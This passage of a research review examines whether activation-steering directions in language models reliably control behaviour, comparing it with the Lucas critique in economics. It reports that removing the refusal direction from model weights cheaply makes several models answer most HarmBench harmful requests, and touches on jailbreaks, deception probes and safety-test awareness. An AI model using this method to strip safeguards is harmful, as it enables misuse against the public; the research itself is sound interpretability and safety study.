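Arditi and colleagues also made the ablation permanent by removing the direction from every weight matrix that writes to the residual stream. This is mathematically equivalent to ablating the direction during each run, and it cost less than $5 of computing for a 70-billion-parameter model. They tested the edited models on 159 harmful requests from the HarmBench benchmark. The table shows the percentage of requests that produced a harmful answer, with and without the system prompt (the standing instructions that a developer places before the conversation).

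| Model | Unmodified, default system prompt | Direction removed, default system prompt | Direction removed, no system prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 7B | 7.0 | 79.2 | 74.8 |
| Qwen 14B | 9.5 | 84.3 | 74.8 |
| Qwen 72B | 8.5 | 78.0 | 79.2 |
| Llama 2 7B | 0.0 | 22.6 | 79.9 |
| Llama 2 13B | 0.5 | 6.9 | 61.0 |
| Llama 2 70B | 0.0 | 4.4 | 62.9 |

The intervention had little effect on the models' other abilities. Scores on tests of general knowledge, reasoning and school mathematics mostly stayed within the margin of error, though Qwen 7B fell from 48.1 to 41.8 per cent in mathematics. But all 13 models scored 1.0 to 5.9 percentage points lower on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common falsehoods. Arditi and colleagues point out that the test's questions about conspiracies and stereotypes come close to the topics that models refuse to discuss.

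### One direction or many

Arditi and colleagues concluded that a single direction was necessary and sufficient for refusal, but they allowed that it might represent "harm" or "danger" rather than refusal itself.

Later work still finds the effect but has revised the explanation of it. *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety across languages, summarises two of the main revisions. In 2025, Wollschläger and colleagues found cones of directions, each containing infinitely many that can control refusal. In the same year, Zhao and colleagues separated a direction for harmfulness, which they read at the instruction, from a direction for refusal, which they read at the template tokens after it. Some jailbreaks stop the refusal while the model still represents the request as harmful.

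*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compares 11 kinds of refusal, including refusals because a request is unsafe, too vague, or beyond the model's abilities. Each kind has its own direction, but steering along any of them produces much the same trade-off between refusing what the model should refuse and refusing harmless requests. Other components of refusal remain after ablation, which is evidence against the claim that one direction is necessary.

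These findings are mostly good news for someone who only wants to control a model, because many directions will work. Researchers still use the original method. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) applies it to the newer Qwen3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B, and confirms that adding and removing the direction has the expected effects before using it to measure refusal.

### An average over the prompts tested

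Joshi and colleagues accept that steering can show that an intervention changes refusal under the tested conditions. In their view, it does not show that the researcher has found *the* mechanism of refusal or that the effect will extend to new jailbreaks. The measured effect is an average over a particular set of prompts.

The HarmBench results show how much an edit's effect can depend on the system prompt. The edited Llama 2 7B answered about 80 per cent of harmful requests without a system prompt and 23 per cent with the default one, so a test without the prompt would not have predicted the model's behaviour with it. Arditi and colleagues then tried 12 system prompts. The success rate averaged 30.0 per cent in Llama 2 7B, with a standard deviation of 23.3 points, and 76.7 per cent in Qwen 7B, with a standard deviation of 5.9 points.

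The wording of the default prompts does not seem to explain the difference between the models. Llama 2's prompt contains detailed safety guidelines and Qwen's does not, but when the researchers gave Llama 2's prompt to Qwen 7B and 14B, the rates fell only slightly, to 75.5 and 78.0 per cent. In Woodward's terms, the effect of removing the direction is fairly invariant to the system prompt in Qwen and much less so in Llama 2. The researchers could not have found this difference using only the original set of harmful and harmless instructions.

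A good reply is to test the direction under the conditions in which people will use the model, which Lucas's economists could rarely do. But this works only for conditions that somebody can list in advance, and nobody can test a direction against jailbreaks that don't exist yet.

### Pathways the model does not normally use

A second objection is that an intervention may succeed for the wrong reason. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, studied activation patching, which copies activations from one run of a model into another. For example, a researcher runs a model on "The Eiffel Tower is in" and on "The Colosseum is in", then copies part of the first activation into the second run. If the model now answers "Paris", the copied part seems to contain the location. Patching along a direction v copies only the projection:

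h′ = h_B + (v·h_A − v·h_B)v

where h_A is the activation to copy from and h_B the activation to change.

Makelov and colleagues demonstrate the problem in a tiny network that returns whatever number it receives. For an input x, it computes three hidden numbers (x, 0, x) and outputs 0 times the first plus 2 times the second plus 1 times the third.

1. The first hidden number varies with the input but has no effect on the output. It is disconnected.
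2. The second could affect the output, but it is always 0 in normal runs. It is dormant.
3. The third carries the input to the output, and the network relies on it alone.
4. Let v point equally along the first two, so v = (1/√2, 1/√2, 0). The third number plays no part in v.
5. Copy along v from a run with input 5 into a run with input 1. The activations are (5, 0, 5) and (1, 0, 1), and their projections differ by 4/√2, so the patch adds (2, 2, 0).
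6. The patched activation is (3, 2, 1), and the output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5.

The network behaves as if it had received a 5, although the third number is still 1. This requires both parts of v, because the disconnected part carries the information about the input and the dormant part affects the output.

The same thing happened in GPT-2 Small, an early language model. The model had to complete sentences such as one in which Mary and John go to a shop and John then hands something to somebody. The right answer is "Mary", the name that has appeared only once. Makelov and colleagues studied the part of layer 8 that processes each token separately, which earlier work had found to be unimportant for this task. This part expands the activation to 3,072 numbers and then compresses the result to 768, so at least 2,304 dimensions have no effect on the rest of the model. They trained a direction to weaken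 the model's preference for the right name, and it reduced that preference by 46.7 per cent, measured in log-odds. Without the part of the direction that lay in those dimensions, the reduction was only 13.5 per cent. Copying all 3,072 numbers slightly strengthened the preference for the right name.

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) reject the word "illusion". They show that the third hidden number in the toy network, which everyone agrees is the real route, also fails the test. If you remove the part of that direction disconnected from the output, patching a 5 into a run with input 1 gives 1.8 instead of 5. They also consider the GPT-2 effect too weak to matter, since the patch changed the model's answer in at most 4.2 per cent of cases.

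Their first point does show that the test is unreliable on its own, but Makelov and colleagues had other evidence. When they replaced the weights of that part of the layer with random numbers, they found a direction with an even stronger effect, so the effect can hardly depend on anything the layer had learned. Geiger also co-authored the conference version of the paper (Makelov, Lange and colleagues, 2024), which keeps the word "illusion".

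Most steering is less exposed to this problem because it acts on the residual stream. Every update to a token passes through the stream, so information cannot bypass the point of intervention at that token. In GPT-2, intervening on a direction in the residual stream changed the answer in 74.8 per cent of cases, and removing the part of the direction that the relevant later components do not use made little difference. Makelov and colleagues therefore recommend intervening in the residual stream.

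Some evidence also suggests that models use the refusal direction in normal runs. When Arditi and colleagues added a nonsensical string to harmful requests, Qwen 1.8B complied, and activity along the refusal direction fell to about the level for harmless requests. A random string of the same length left the activity high. This test covered only one string and one model.

### Control without a faithful explanation

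Someone who steers a model for practical purposes might want only a dependable effect, however the model produces it. Makelov and colleagues concede this point for fact editing, where an edit is supposed to change the model, so they don't consider it a flaw if the edit works through a dormant pathway. Joshi and colleagues discuss a broader version of this position from Nanda and others, who argued in 2025 that researchers should judge work on model internals by results on well-chosen practical tasks.

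The toy network supports the practical view. In normal runs, the projection along the misleading direction v is x/√2 and the output is x, so the observed slope is √2. Adding αv raises the output by 2α/√2, so the slope under steering is also √2. The observed relationship therefore predicts the effect of steering exactly, even though the network does not use that route in normal runs.

But suppose retraining changes the weight on the dormant number from 2 to 0. The output is still x for every input, so ordinary tests detect no difference, and the observed slope is still √2. Steering along v now does nothing, but steering along the third number still works because the network needs that route to do its task. An accurate account of the mechanism therefore helps a developer predict which changes will break steering.

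Joshi and colleagues similarly object that success on a practical task is evidence about other situations only if it rules out explanations that would work on the task but fail elsewhere. They cite edits to a model's knowledge that stop working when someone rephrases the question, and probes that fail on new kinds of text.

Developers can partly address this by repeating the test whenever the model or its setting changes. Retesting is easy for refusal, because refusals are easy to recognise. It is harder when developers use steering to learn how a model behaves when it does not recognise a safety test, because they have no independent record of the right answer. If training itself alters the relationship between a direction and the model's behaviour, retesting also comes too late for persona vectors, which are directions for character traits that researchers have used during training. A steered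 model may also be in a state that no prompt would produce, in which case its behaviour may not show what the unsteered model would do.

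## The case that reliability depends on the size and kind of intervention

Many economists accepted Lucas's logic and kept using their old models. They asked how much the estimated parameters change when policy changes, and whether the change is large enough to spoil a prediction. Sergi's *DSGE Models and the Lucas Critique* describes two readings of Lucas's paper that took shape in the 1980s. One holds, on theoretical grounds, that a model built from people's preferences and the available technology has stable parameters. The other treats stability as a claim to test against data. Lucas gave the second reading some support in 1979, when he and Thomas Sargent wrote that whether a model has this kind of stability is "an empirical, not a theoretical" question.

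In 1984, Olivier Blanchard tested whether two old economic relationships still held after the US Federal Reserve sharply tightened its policy in 1979. He found that the relationship between short-term and long-term interest rates had shifted, but the Phillips curve had not. On this third view, a relationship holds under some interventions but not others, and researchers have to measure which.

### Super exogeneity

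Econometricians call a relationship super exogenous if its parameters stay the same when the process that generates the policy variable changes. *The Lucas Critique and the Stability of Empirical Models* (Lubik and Surico, 2006) describes a two-part test of this property. The economist first shows that the central bank changed how it sets interest rates, then checks whether the equations for output and inflation also changed, as Lucas's argument predicts. The first part is essential because a slope that stays steady under an unchanged policy is not evidence of how it would behave if the policy changed.

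In Lucas's consumption example, the slope of spending on income would fail the test, while the fraction of permanent income that people spend would pass.

Ericsson and Irons (1995), in *The Lucas Critique in Practice*, checked the evidence in every article in the Social Science Citation Index that cited Lucas's paper and found virtually none that supported the critique. They also used British data on the demand for money to show how a test of super exogeneity can refute the critique, and reported that numerous other studies had done the same for other relationships. Estrella and Fuhrer (1999), in *Are “Deep” Parameters Stable?*, cite this survey to support the point that careful formal tests were hard to find, so the critique lacked support partly because few economists had tested it.

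### Models built to escape the critique

After 1976, many economists replaced the old equations with forward-looking ones, in which people's expectations affect what they do today. Estrella and Fuhrer tested whether the new equations were more stable, using US data from 1966 to 1997. They first confirmed that the Federal Reserve had changed its behaviour. An equation for its interest rate, fitted to data up to autumn 1979, had a typical error of 0.77 percentage points before that date and 1.85 afterwards.

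They then fitted each model twice, once with the same parameters throughout and once with separate parameters before and after 1979, and calculated the probability that chance alone would improve the fit as much. For the backward-looking model, which used only past values, the probability was 0.35, so there was no sign that the parameters had changed. For two forward-looking models, it was 0.0015 and about 10⁻¹⁴.

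The backward-looking model did less well when Estrella and Fuhrer searched for the worst break instead of fixing the date in advance. They found one in 1983 (p = 0.019). The worst result for a forward-looking model should also be read with caution, because it came entirely from shifts in average inflation and output. The model fitted so poorly that the test could not have detected much change in its slopes. Estrella and Fuhrer concluded that no model is strictly invariant to policy, and that economists should test every model for stability before using it to give advice. They added that passing such a test doesn't prove a model is stable, especially under changes that have not happened yet.

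### Small effects or weak tests

In *Assessing the Lucas Critique in Monetary Policy Models*, Rudebusch (2002) examined why the old equations held up after the Federal Reserve changed its rule, if people look ahead. He simulated economies in which the Lucas critique held by construction, because people looked ahead and knew the central bank's rule. Each simulation ran for 120 quarters under an estimate of the Federal Reserve's earlier rule and 120 under an estimate of its later one. Rudebusch fitted backward-looking equations to the results and tested them for a break, 5,000 times for each combination of model and rules. The test found a break in 6 per cent of simulations in the median case and 15.8 per cent in the highest, compared with a false alarm rate of about 5 per cent when nothing has changed.

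Rudebusch's explanation is that the parameters moved only slightly. In a simplified version, he raised the central bank's response to inflation from 1.1 to 2.5. When people looked ahead only moderately, the effect of last period's output on this period's fell from 0.92 to 0.91. When nearly all of their behaviour depended on expectations, it fell from 0.65 to 0.43. Interest rates also have a fairly weak effect on output in his estimates, which limits how much a new rule for setting them can matter. When he roughly doubled that effect, the highest detection rate rose to 45 per cent. He thought weak tests were unlikely to explain the apparent stability, because the same tests had found breaks in the Federal Reserve's own rule and in several forward-looking models. He still warned against using the old equations to evaluate policies outside historical experience.

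Lubik and Surico argue that the usual test, the Chow test, can miss changes in a relationship after a change of policy. The test compares the errors of a single equation fitted to the whole period with the errors of separate equations for each part. It relies on random errors being equally large in both parts, but a change of policy can alter their size too. In Lubik and Surico's simulated economy, the typical error in the inflation equation fell from 1.55 to 0.65 after the policy change. The Chow test detected the change in that equation in only 9 per cent of simulations, while a test that allowed for unequal errors detected it in 45 per cent. For output, the rates were 3 and 17 per cent. On US data from 1960 to 2005, the Chow test found no break in output or inflation, while a corrected test found breaks in both.

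The two simulations differ in the size of the policy change. Estimates suggest that before 1979 the Federal Reserve raised interest rates by less than the rise in inflation. In standard theory, such a rule allows more than one path for the economy. Rudebusch adjusted the early rules to rule out multiple paths, because his method needs a stable system, while Lubik and Surico allowed them. When Lubik and Surico tried a milder change, between two rules that each allow only one path, the corrected test detected the change in the inflation equation only 23 per cent of the time. So the disagreement is partly about whether the policy change around 1980 was large.

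### Modest interventions

Leeper and Zha (2003), in *Modest policy interventions*, proposed a measure of an intervention's size that a central bank can calculate before it acts. They split the effect of a policy into two parts. The direct effect is what happens if people go on believing that the usual policy regime is in force. The expectations-formation effect, which concerned Lucas, is what changes because people come to suspect a new regime. They call an intervention modest if it doesn't noticeably shift those beliefs. A linear model estimated beforehand still predicts the effects of such an intervention.

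Leeper and Zha's statistic is an intervention's direct effect on a variable, such as output or prices, divided by the standard deviation of the effects that ordinary policy surprises have over the same period. An earlier version of their paper, *Modest Policy Interventions* (2002), called an intervention modest if the statistic was below 2 in absolute value. The published definition is looser and requires only that the statistic not be close to 2.

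Persistence matters because pushes in the same direction add up, while independent surprises partly cancel. Suppose ordinary monthly surprises have a standard deviation of 1, are independent, and keep their full effect for four years. Their sum over 48 months then has a standard deviation of √48, or about 6.9. If a central bank instead pushes in the same direction by two-thirds of a standard deviation every month, each push is ordinary, but they add up to an unusually large total of 32, which is about 4.6 standard deviations of the ordinary sum.

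Leeper and Zha compared this steady push with a brief one of 8 standard deviations a month for four months, which also adds up to 32. They simulated an economy that switches between low and high money growth, and measured the effects on output after four years in standard deviations of the direct effect. The steady push had a direct effect of 3.45 and an expectations-formation effect of −3.50, which cancelled it. People's confidence that the low-growth regime was in force fell from 98 to 4 per cent. The brief push also convinced people that the regime had changed, but they returned to their earlier belief when it stopped. After four years, its direct effect on output was 0.22 and its expectations-formation effect was −0.17.

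A high statistic is a warning that the expectations-formation effect may be large, but it doesn't prove that it is. When Leeper and Zha made the two regimes more alike, the steady push had nearly the same direct effect on output, 3.32, but an expectations-formation effect of only −0.06. A low statistic can also mislead if people already doubt that the current regime will last.

Leeper and Zha considered the choices open to the Federal Reserve in autumn 1990. Raising the interest rate to about 8.95 per cent over four months, instead of letting it fall to 6.91 as the bank did, would have been modest, with statistics of −0.69 for output and −1.49 for prices. Yet it would have raised the estimated chance of a recession in 1991 from 27 to 53 per cent, so a modest intervention can still have large consequences. Keeping the rate at 8.20 per cent for four years was not modest, with statistics of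 −7.09 for output and −4.51 for prices, because holding a rate as conditions change takes larger and larger departures from the bank's usual behaviour. Leeper and Zha found that many of the options the Federal Reserve routinely discusses are modest. However, the link between a low statistic and stable beliefs comes from their simulations, since nobody can observe how people would have reacted to a policy that the bank did not adopt.

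### Predicting a new rule from measured effects

Modest interventions do not change the policy rule. *What Can Time-Series Regressions Tell Us About Policy Counterfactuals?* (McKay and Wolf, 2021) showed that economists can also predict the effect of a new rule that everyone understands, without a full model of how people make decisions. To do this, they need to have measured the effects of enough different policy surprises, including announcements about future policy. The result assumes that the economy responds linearly and that the rule affects people's behavior only through the current and expected path of the policy instrument, such as the interest rate.

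A small example with two years has the same structure as theirs:

1. With the interest rate at its normal level, output will be 10 above normal this year and 4 above normal next year.
2. Past surprises show that raising the rate by 1 this year lowers this year's output by 1. Announcing now that the rate will be 1 higher next year lowers output by 1 in both years.
3. The central bank is considering a new rule, under which the rate is always as far above normal as output is.
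4. Suppose it keeps the old rule but raises the rate by 4 this year and announces a rise of 2 for next year. Output is then 10 − 4 − 2 = 4 this year and 4 − 2 = 2 next year.
5. The rate equals output in both years, as the new rule requires. People expect the same rates as they would under the new rule, and rates are all they react to, so they behave in the same way.

An economist who used only unannounced surprises would wrongly calculate this year's output as 5 instead of 4, because the calculation would assume that people do not expect next year's rise.

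In practice, economists have not measured enough kinds of surprise. Caravello, McKay and Wolf (2026), in *Evaluating Monetary Policy Counterfactuals*, find that most existing evidence concerns short-lived changes in interest rates. They fitted four models that matched this evidence about equally well but disagreed about the effects of a change announced four years ahead. Inflation reacted strongly at once in the models where firms and unions looked fully ahead when setting prices and wages, and it reacted later in the models where they paid less attention to the distant future.

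Whether this matters depends on the question. Caravello and colleagues asked how volatile US output would have been between 1960 and 2019 under a policy that aimed to stabilise output, inflation and interest rates. Actual volatility was 3.05. They estimated 2.15 using measured effects alone, and between 1.54 and 1.80 using the four models. But for the inflation that began in 2021, the answer depended on persistent changes in rates, and therefore on the choice of model. In the standard models, the central bank could have lowered inflation by promising future policy, with little or no short-run loss of output. In the models with less attentive firms and unions, such a promise did not work.

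### A standard for steering

None of these economists wrote about language models. The standard set out here applies their tests to steering by analogy and does not come from any agreed practice among steering researchers.

The interventional slope takes the place of the economists' parameters. The direct effect becomes the change in behaviour predicted from a slope measured beforehand, and the expectations-formation effect becomes the gap between that prediction and what the model does. The gap can come from later layers that respond differently outside the usual range, or from prompts that change the response, but not from learning, because the model is frozen. Researchers can measure the gap directly by steering the model, which Leeper and Zha could not do with an economy.

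Over a stated range of prompts, strengths and model versions, a steering intervention is modest if a relationship estimated beforehand predicts its effect within a tolerance chosen in advance. That relationship could be the slope observed in unsteered data or an interventional slope from earlier experiments. Success with the observed slope is the stronger result, because it shows that the effect was predictable from unsteered data alone.

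| What varies | What researchers would check | Result that would show a modest intervention |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts | New topics, languages, system prompts, conversation lengths and jailbreaks, none of them used to find the direction | The earlier slope predicts the effect in each group, as well as on average |
| Strengths | Several values of α in both directions, up to the largest in use, on single tokens and on whole replies | The earlier slope predicts the effect at every value, including the extremes |
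| Model versions | Each fine-tuned, compressed or updated version, with the same vector | The old version's slope predicts the new version's response |

A new model's activations may have a different number of dimensions, in which case the old vector can't be added to them. Researchers can still check whether the same method for finding a direction gives a similar slope.

Suppose earlier experiments gave a slope of 0.20, and a developer can accept an error of 25 per cent either way, which allows a slope from 0.15 to 0.25. If new prompts give a 95 per cent confidence interval of 0.17 to 0.22, the intervention passes, while an interval of 0.04 to 0.10 fails. An interval of 0.10 to 0.24 is inconclusive, and the developer needs more prompts. The economists' stability tests would have passed that last result, because they rejected stability only when the data could rule out the old value. Lubik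 and Surico's simulations show how often such a test can miss a real change. The developer should also allow the noise to differ between groups of prompts, and could secretly halve the vector in some runs to confirm that the test detects the change.

Some earlier results can be judged by this standard. On Llama 2 13B, steering towards inventing facts had twice the effect of steering away from it. Each effect differs by a third from what a single fitted slope predicts, which is outside a tolerance of a quarter even over this narrow range, though a separate slope for each direction might be within it. Removing the refusal direction counted as modest across system prompts in Qwen 7B, where the result without a prompt was close to the average with one, but it was far from modest in Llama 2 7B.

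A simple first check, based on Leeper and Zha's statistic, is to divide α by the standard deviation of the projection in unsteered runs. For the four toy replies, that standard deviation is about 3.4, so a strength of 5 is about 1.5 standard deviations and a strength of 50 is nearly 15. Researchers usually add the vector at every token, so its effect persists over a long reply while ordinary variation partly cancels out. If the average projection of a whole reply has a standard deviation of only 1, a strength of 5 is five standard deviations, far outside the normal range for replies. The cut-off of 2 has no special meaning for a network, which has no beliefs about a policy regime to revise. Researchers can use the check to decide which interventions most need testing, but not as a substitute for testing them.

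McKay and Wolf's method also has a counterpart in steering. Their condition that people react only to the instrument holds exactly in a frozen model, because later layers receive only the altered activations, not the rule that altered them. A floor that adds 3 at some token has the same effect as a fixed vector that adds 3 there. Researchers could therefore predict the effect of a new rule from the measured effects of simpler vectors, provided that those effects add up, which they can also check. If steering the first half of a reply raises the behaviour score by 0.3 and steering the second half raises it by 0.2, steering both should raise it by 0.5.

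When developers train on a probe's reading, that condition no longer holds, because the weights come to depend on the rule. Developers would then need to measure the slope again at several penalty sizes and at several points during training. The training would count as modest up to the largest penalty at which the original slope still predicted the model's behaviour.

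## Whether the direction that predicts a behaviour also causes it

Researchers usually begin with a direction that detects a behaviour and hope it will also control that behaviour. A toy model shows how a direction can detect a behaviour without controlling it. Suppose two numbers in an activation, a and b, each have mean 0 and variance 1 on ordinary prompts, and their correlation is 0.9. The later layers use a to produce the behaviour and ignore b, so the behaviour score is B = a.

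A researcher who records only b finds a slope of 0.9 and a correlation of 0.9, so b explains 81 per cent (0.9²) of the variation in the behaviour. But raising b by 2 adds nothing to the score, because a does not change, even though the slope predicts an increase of 1.8.

Directions found in practice often mix a component that causes the behaviour with one that only correlates with it. Suppose a researcher compares replies that show the behaviour with replies that don't, and the difference in b between the two groups is 0.9 times the difference in a. The difference in means is then proportional to (1, 0.9), or (0.74, 0.67) at length one. Steering by 2 along this direction adds about 1.5, because only the part along a has any effect. This is close to the 1.4 predicted by the observed slope of 0.71, even though the part along b does nothing.

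### Correlations that come from the prompts

People take different risks after a loss depending on whether they have settled it or it still exists only on paper. *Representation Without Control* (Walsh and Barkett, 2026) studied this distinction in Gemma 3 4B, using the difference in mean activations at layer 18 between matched prompts about settled and open outcomes. The resulting direction also separated settled from open outcomes in new prompts. When the projection onto this direction was one standard deviation higher, the model bet 84 Swiss francs more, on a scale from 1 to 1,000. After Walsh and Barkett controlled for features of the prompt, such as its subject and the amount at stake, the difference fell to 5 francs, which is indistinguishable from zero.

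They then steered along the direction on 648 prompts, at four strengths towards settled outcomes and one towards open outcomes. The median change in the bet was zero at all five settings, and the mean bet rose slightly whichever way they steered. However, when they asked the model directly whether an outcome was settled, steering along a closely related direction raised the share of "settled" answers only from 14 to 20 per cent. The steering may have barely changed how the model represented the outcome, in which case the experiment is weak evidence on whether that representation affects its bets.

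If two quantities have a correlation of exactly 1, we cannot tell from the data which one a direction detects. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) calls this perfect aliasing. In the paper's game, a model learns a secret number, 0 or 1, and has to report it truthfully to an ally and falsely to a rival. In conversations with allies, the true number and the required answer are always the same, so a probe fitted to those conversations could be detecting either.

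Jayabahu scored the probes by AUROC, the chance that a probe gives a random positive case a higher score than a random negative one. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. In a version of Gemma 2 9B trained to play the game, the probe fitted on conversations with allies scored 0.006 as a truth detector on conversations with rivals, so its ranking was almost exactly backwards. A probe fitted on both kinds of conversation scored 1.000. More conversations with allies would not have revealed the problem, because the truth and the required answer can be told apart only in cases where they differ.

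### Detecting invented entities without controlling the answer

Galeone and colleagues compared a behaviour that one direction both detects and controls with one where the direction that detects it does not control it. The first behaviour was output format. When asked for data in the JSON format, Gemma 2 2B always puts it between code fences, the rows of backticks that mark off code in a chat. The researchers subtracted the output weights for a fence from those for an opening brace, the character that begins plain JSON. The resulting direction distinguished fenced replies from unfenced ones. Adding it in layers 20 to 25 at a strength of 3.5 removed the fences from every reply and left the answers correct. None of 100 random directions of the same length affected the fences.

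The second behaviour was answering questions about things that do not exist. From layer 5 onwards, a probe separated questions about invented entities from questions about real ones with an AUROC of 1.000. The difference in means also separated them perfectly, but adding it made the model refuse less often and invent more.

Galeone and colleagues built another detecting direction from the output weights for cautious openings such as "Unfortunately", minus those for confident openings such as "The". Adding this direction reduced invention from about 70 to 40 per cent. They built a controlling direction the same way from words that begin a refusal, such as "cannot". The cautious direction was about 83 degrees from this refusal direction (a cosine of 0.12), and the difference in means was about 93 degrees from it.

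The model's final step helps explain why such a clear signal has so little influence. When the question is about the capital of Norlandia, the activation at layer 25 gives a probability of about 99 per cent to "Nor", the first fragment of the copied name. The part of the activation at right angles to the detecting direction is typically 12 times as large as the part along it. The detecting direction also favours "The", a common start to an invented answer, over words such as "fictional".

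Part of the gap may arise because the detector was fitted to labels for whether the entity in the question exists, while steering is meant to change the reply. In the toy model, the entity's existence would be b and the tendency to refuse would be a. A detector fitted to distinguish invented-entity questions that the model answered from those it refused might have given better control.

Turning the cautious direction 15 degrees towards the refusal direction partly solved the problem. Refusals rose from 40 to 73 per cent for obviously invented names and from 13 to 60 per cent for subtler inventions, and the model wrongly refused one of 55 real questions. These increases are relative to no steering, so they do not show how much better the turned direction worked than the original.

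Galeone and colleagues found that the angle between the direction that detects a behaviour and the one that controls it does not predict whether the behaviour can be steered. For output format, a detector built from activations was also nearly at right angles to the controlling direction, although the format was easy to steer. The angle had seemed to be zero only because they had used the same vector for both detection and control. There is also no single detecting direction to measure from, since their two detectors for invented entities were about 84 degrees apart. In a space of 2,304 dimensions, the cosine between two random directions is typically about 1/√2304, or 0.02, so nearly all random pairs are close to perpendicular.

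One suggested alternative is to test whether the direction that controls a behaviour also works as a detector. The format direction does this almost perfectly, but the refusal direction detects invented entities with an AUROC of only about 0.7. Two behaviours are too few to establish a rule, and the test cannot replace steering because a researcher has to find a controlling direction before using it.

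### Capacity, responsiveness and alignment

In *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment*, Shafran and Geva (2026) worked out what determines the effect of a small push. They measure a concept by the total probability the model gives to next tokens that express it. For refusal, these tokens might include "cannot" and "won't".

1. Let z be the model's logits, the raw scores that it gives to every token, and let p be the probabilities that the softmax function computes from them. Let r be a list with a 1 for each token that expresses the concept and a 0 for every other token. The concept's probability is the sum of rᵢpᵢ over all tokens.
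2. Add a small vector v to the activation. The logits change by about u = Jv, where the matrix J records how much each logit changes per unit change in each number of the activation.
3. Probabilities have to add up to 1, so a token gains only if its logit rises by more than the average. The probability of token i changes by about pᵢ(uᵢ − ū), where ū is the average of u weighted by p.
4. Adding up these changes over the concept's tokens gives the covariance between r and u, with each token weighted by its probability.
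5. A covariance is the product of two standard deviations and a correlation. Therefore:

change in the concept's probability ≈ σ(Jv) × σ(r) × corr(r, Jv)

The first factor is capacity, or how much the push changes the relative scores of plausible tokens. The second is responsiveness, which depends on how probable the concept already is. The third is alignment, or whether the push favours the concept's tokens over others. For a vector of length one, the product of the three factors is the interventional slope at small strengths in a single context. The formula does not include how well v detects the concept.

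Suppose the possible next tokens are "cannot", with a probability of 0.2, and "Sure" and "Here", with 0.4 each. Only "cannot" expresses refusal, so responsiveness is √(0.2 × 0.8) = 0.4. A push that raises the logit of "cannot" by 0.1 has a capacity of 0.04 and an alignment of 1. The product of these three values is 0.016, so the probability of refusal rises to about 0.216. A push that raises all three logits equally has zero capacity and doesn't change the probabilities. A push that raises "Sure" by 0.1 and lowers "Here" by 0.1 has more than twice the capacity of the first push, but its alignment is zero, so the probability of refusal stays at 0.2. If "cannot" had started at 0.001, responsiveness would have been only 0.03.

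Shafran and Geva measured these factors for 50 concepts in four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Capacity was concentrated in the equivalent of 23 to 47 directions, about 1 per cent of the residual stream's dimensions, and these directions varied with the context. Difference-in-means directions had 90 per cent more capacity than random ones, while probe directions had only 38 per cent more.

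Their test of responsiveness measured which tokens gained probability from steering. At strengths that kept the text fluent, about 94.5 per cent of the increase went to tokens that were already among the most likely 2.5 per cent. Random directions showed the same pattern, so the limit on which tokens gain probability seems to come mainly from the context.

Alignment also varied from one context to another. Shafran and Geva calculated the best direction for promoting a concept in one context and tried it in another. Its alignment was less than a tenth of that of the new context's own best direction in early layers, and at most 40 per cent in later layers. Alignment also varied with position within a prompt. In a prompt that gives the colours of two boxes and asks for the colour of the blue one, the direction for "green" had an alignment of 0.88 at the word "green" but only 0.14 at the final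 word. The predicted effect of steering on the answer was 3.2 times as large at "green" as at the final word.

The researchers then steered the model on ordinary web text and compared cases in the top and bottom quarters of each factor. Low capacity reduced the effect by 84 per cent and low responsiveness reduced it by 95 per cent. Low alignment could reverse the effect, so that steering towards a concept suppressed that concept. For very weak steering, these results follow from the algebra. The experiment shows that the factors still matter at the strengths tested, but the researchers measured the probability of particular tokens, not whether a whole reply was honest or harmful.

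Shafran and Geva also used this analysis to build probes that are better at steering. For each concept, they found the 128 directions with the most capacity on average and trained a probe restricted to those directions. These causal probes improved the median steering score by 118 per cent in Gemma 2 9B, 57 per cent in Qwen 2.5 7B, 23 per cent in Mistral 7B and 17 per cent in Llama 3.1 8B. Detection accuracy fell only from 93.8 to 90.4 per cent. Much of what made the ordinary probes poor at steering was therefore unnecessary for detection. But the causal probes often performed about as well as a difference in means, which is much simpler to compute.

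### Detection and steering scores compared

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared detection and steering for 500 concepts in Gemma 2 2B and 9B. For detection, a linear probe had an average AUROC of 0.940 and the difference in means had 0.942. To score steering, a second model rated each reply from 0 to 2 on whether it expressed the concept, followed the instruction and read fluently. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, which is zero if any rating is zero. The probe scored 0.098, the difference in means 0.239, and a prompt asking for the concept 0.894. The probe therefore detected concepts nearly as well as the difference in means but had less than half its steering score. A low score doesn't always mean that a direction has no causal influence, since steering may produce the concept but make the text incoherent.

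AxBench also found that sparse autoencoders steered poorly. *Steering LLMs?* (2026) partly rebuts this, reporting that they can match LoRA, a common form of fine-tuning that trains a small set of added weights, if researchers select and label the features carefully. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) also found that selection matters, in its case for a probe for true and false statements. The features closest to the probe's direction were often not the ones that influenced the model. Selecting features by both closeness and how active they were changed the model's behaviour in 17.6 per cent of cases, nearly three times as often as selecting by closeness alone.

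In *Towards Unifying Interpretability and Control*, Bhalla, Srinivas and colleagues (2024) found that directions taken from a model's own output weights steered it better than probes and steering vectors did. They tested four models, from GPT-2 Small to Llama 3 8B, on ten simple topics such as coffee and San Francisco. They think the probes and steering vectors had probably picked up misleading correlations. However, the aim was to make the model mention particular words, so the task suited directions that correspond to words.

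Billa (2026), in *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*, proposes using the logit lens to predict, before steering, how well it will work. The lens applies the model's final step to an activation from an earlier layer to show which token the model would predict if it stopped there. For 24 concepts with two possible answers each, Billa measured how often the lens gave the right answer at the best layer. The rank correlation between this accuracy and the largest effect of steering was 0.86 to 0.91 across five models. For example, the lens often gave the right continent for a place, and steering raised the probability of the chosen continent by 0.77 in Llama 3.1 8B. The lens almost never gave the right answer for whether a number is odd or even, and steering had almost no effect on that concept.

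An ordinary probe would not have shown where steering fails. One probe was more than 93 per cent accurate at every layer tested, yet steering in the early layers did nothing. Billa's result is less impressive for concepts that the lens could read at least a tenth of the time. For these, the correlation was only about 0.5 in two of the smaller models, though it was 0.84 or more in three others. The test also measured steering by the probability of a single next token, which favours a predictor based on next-token output.

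### Errors that a probe can read but steering cannot correct

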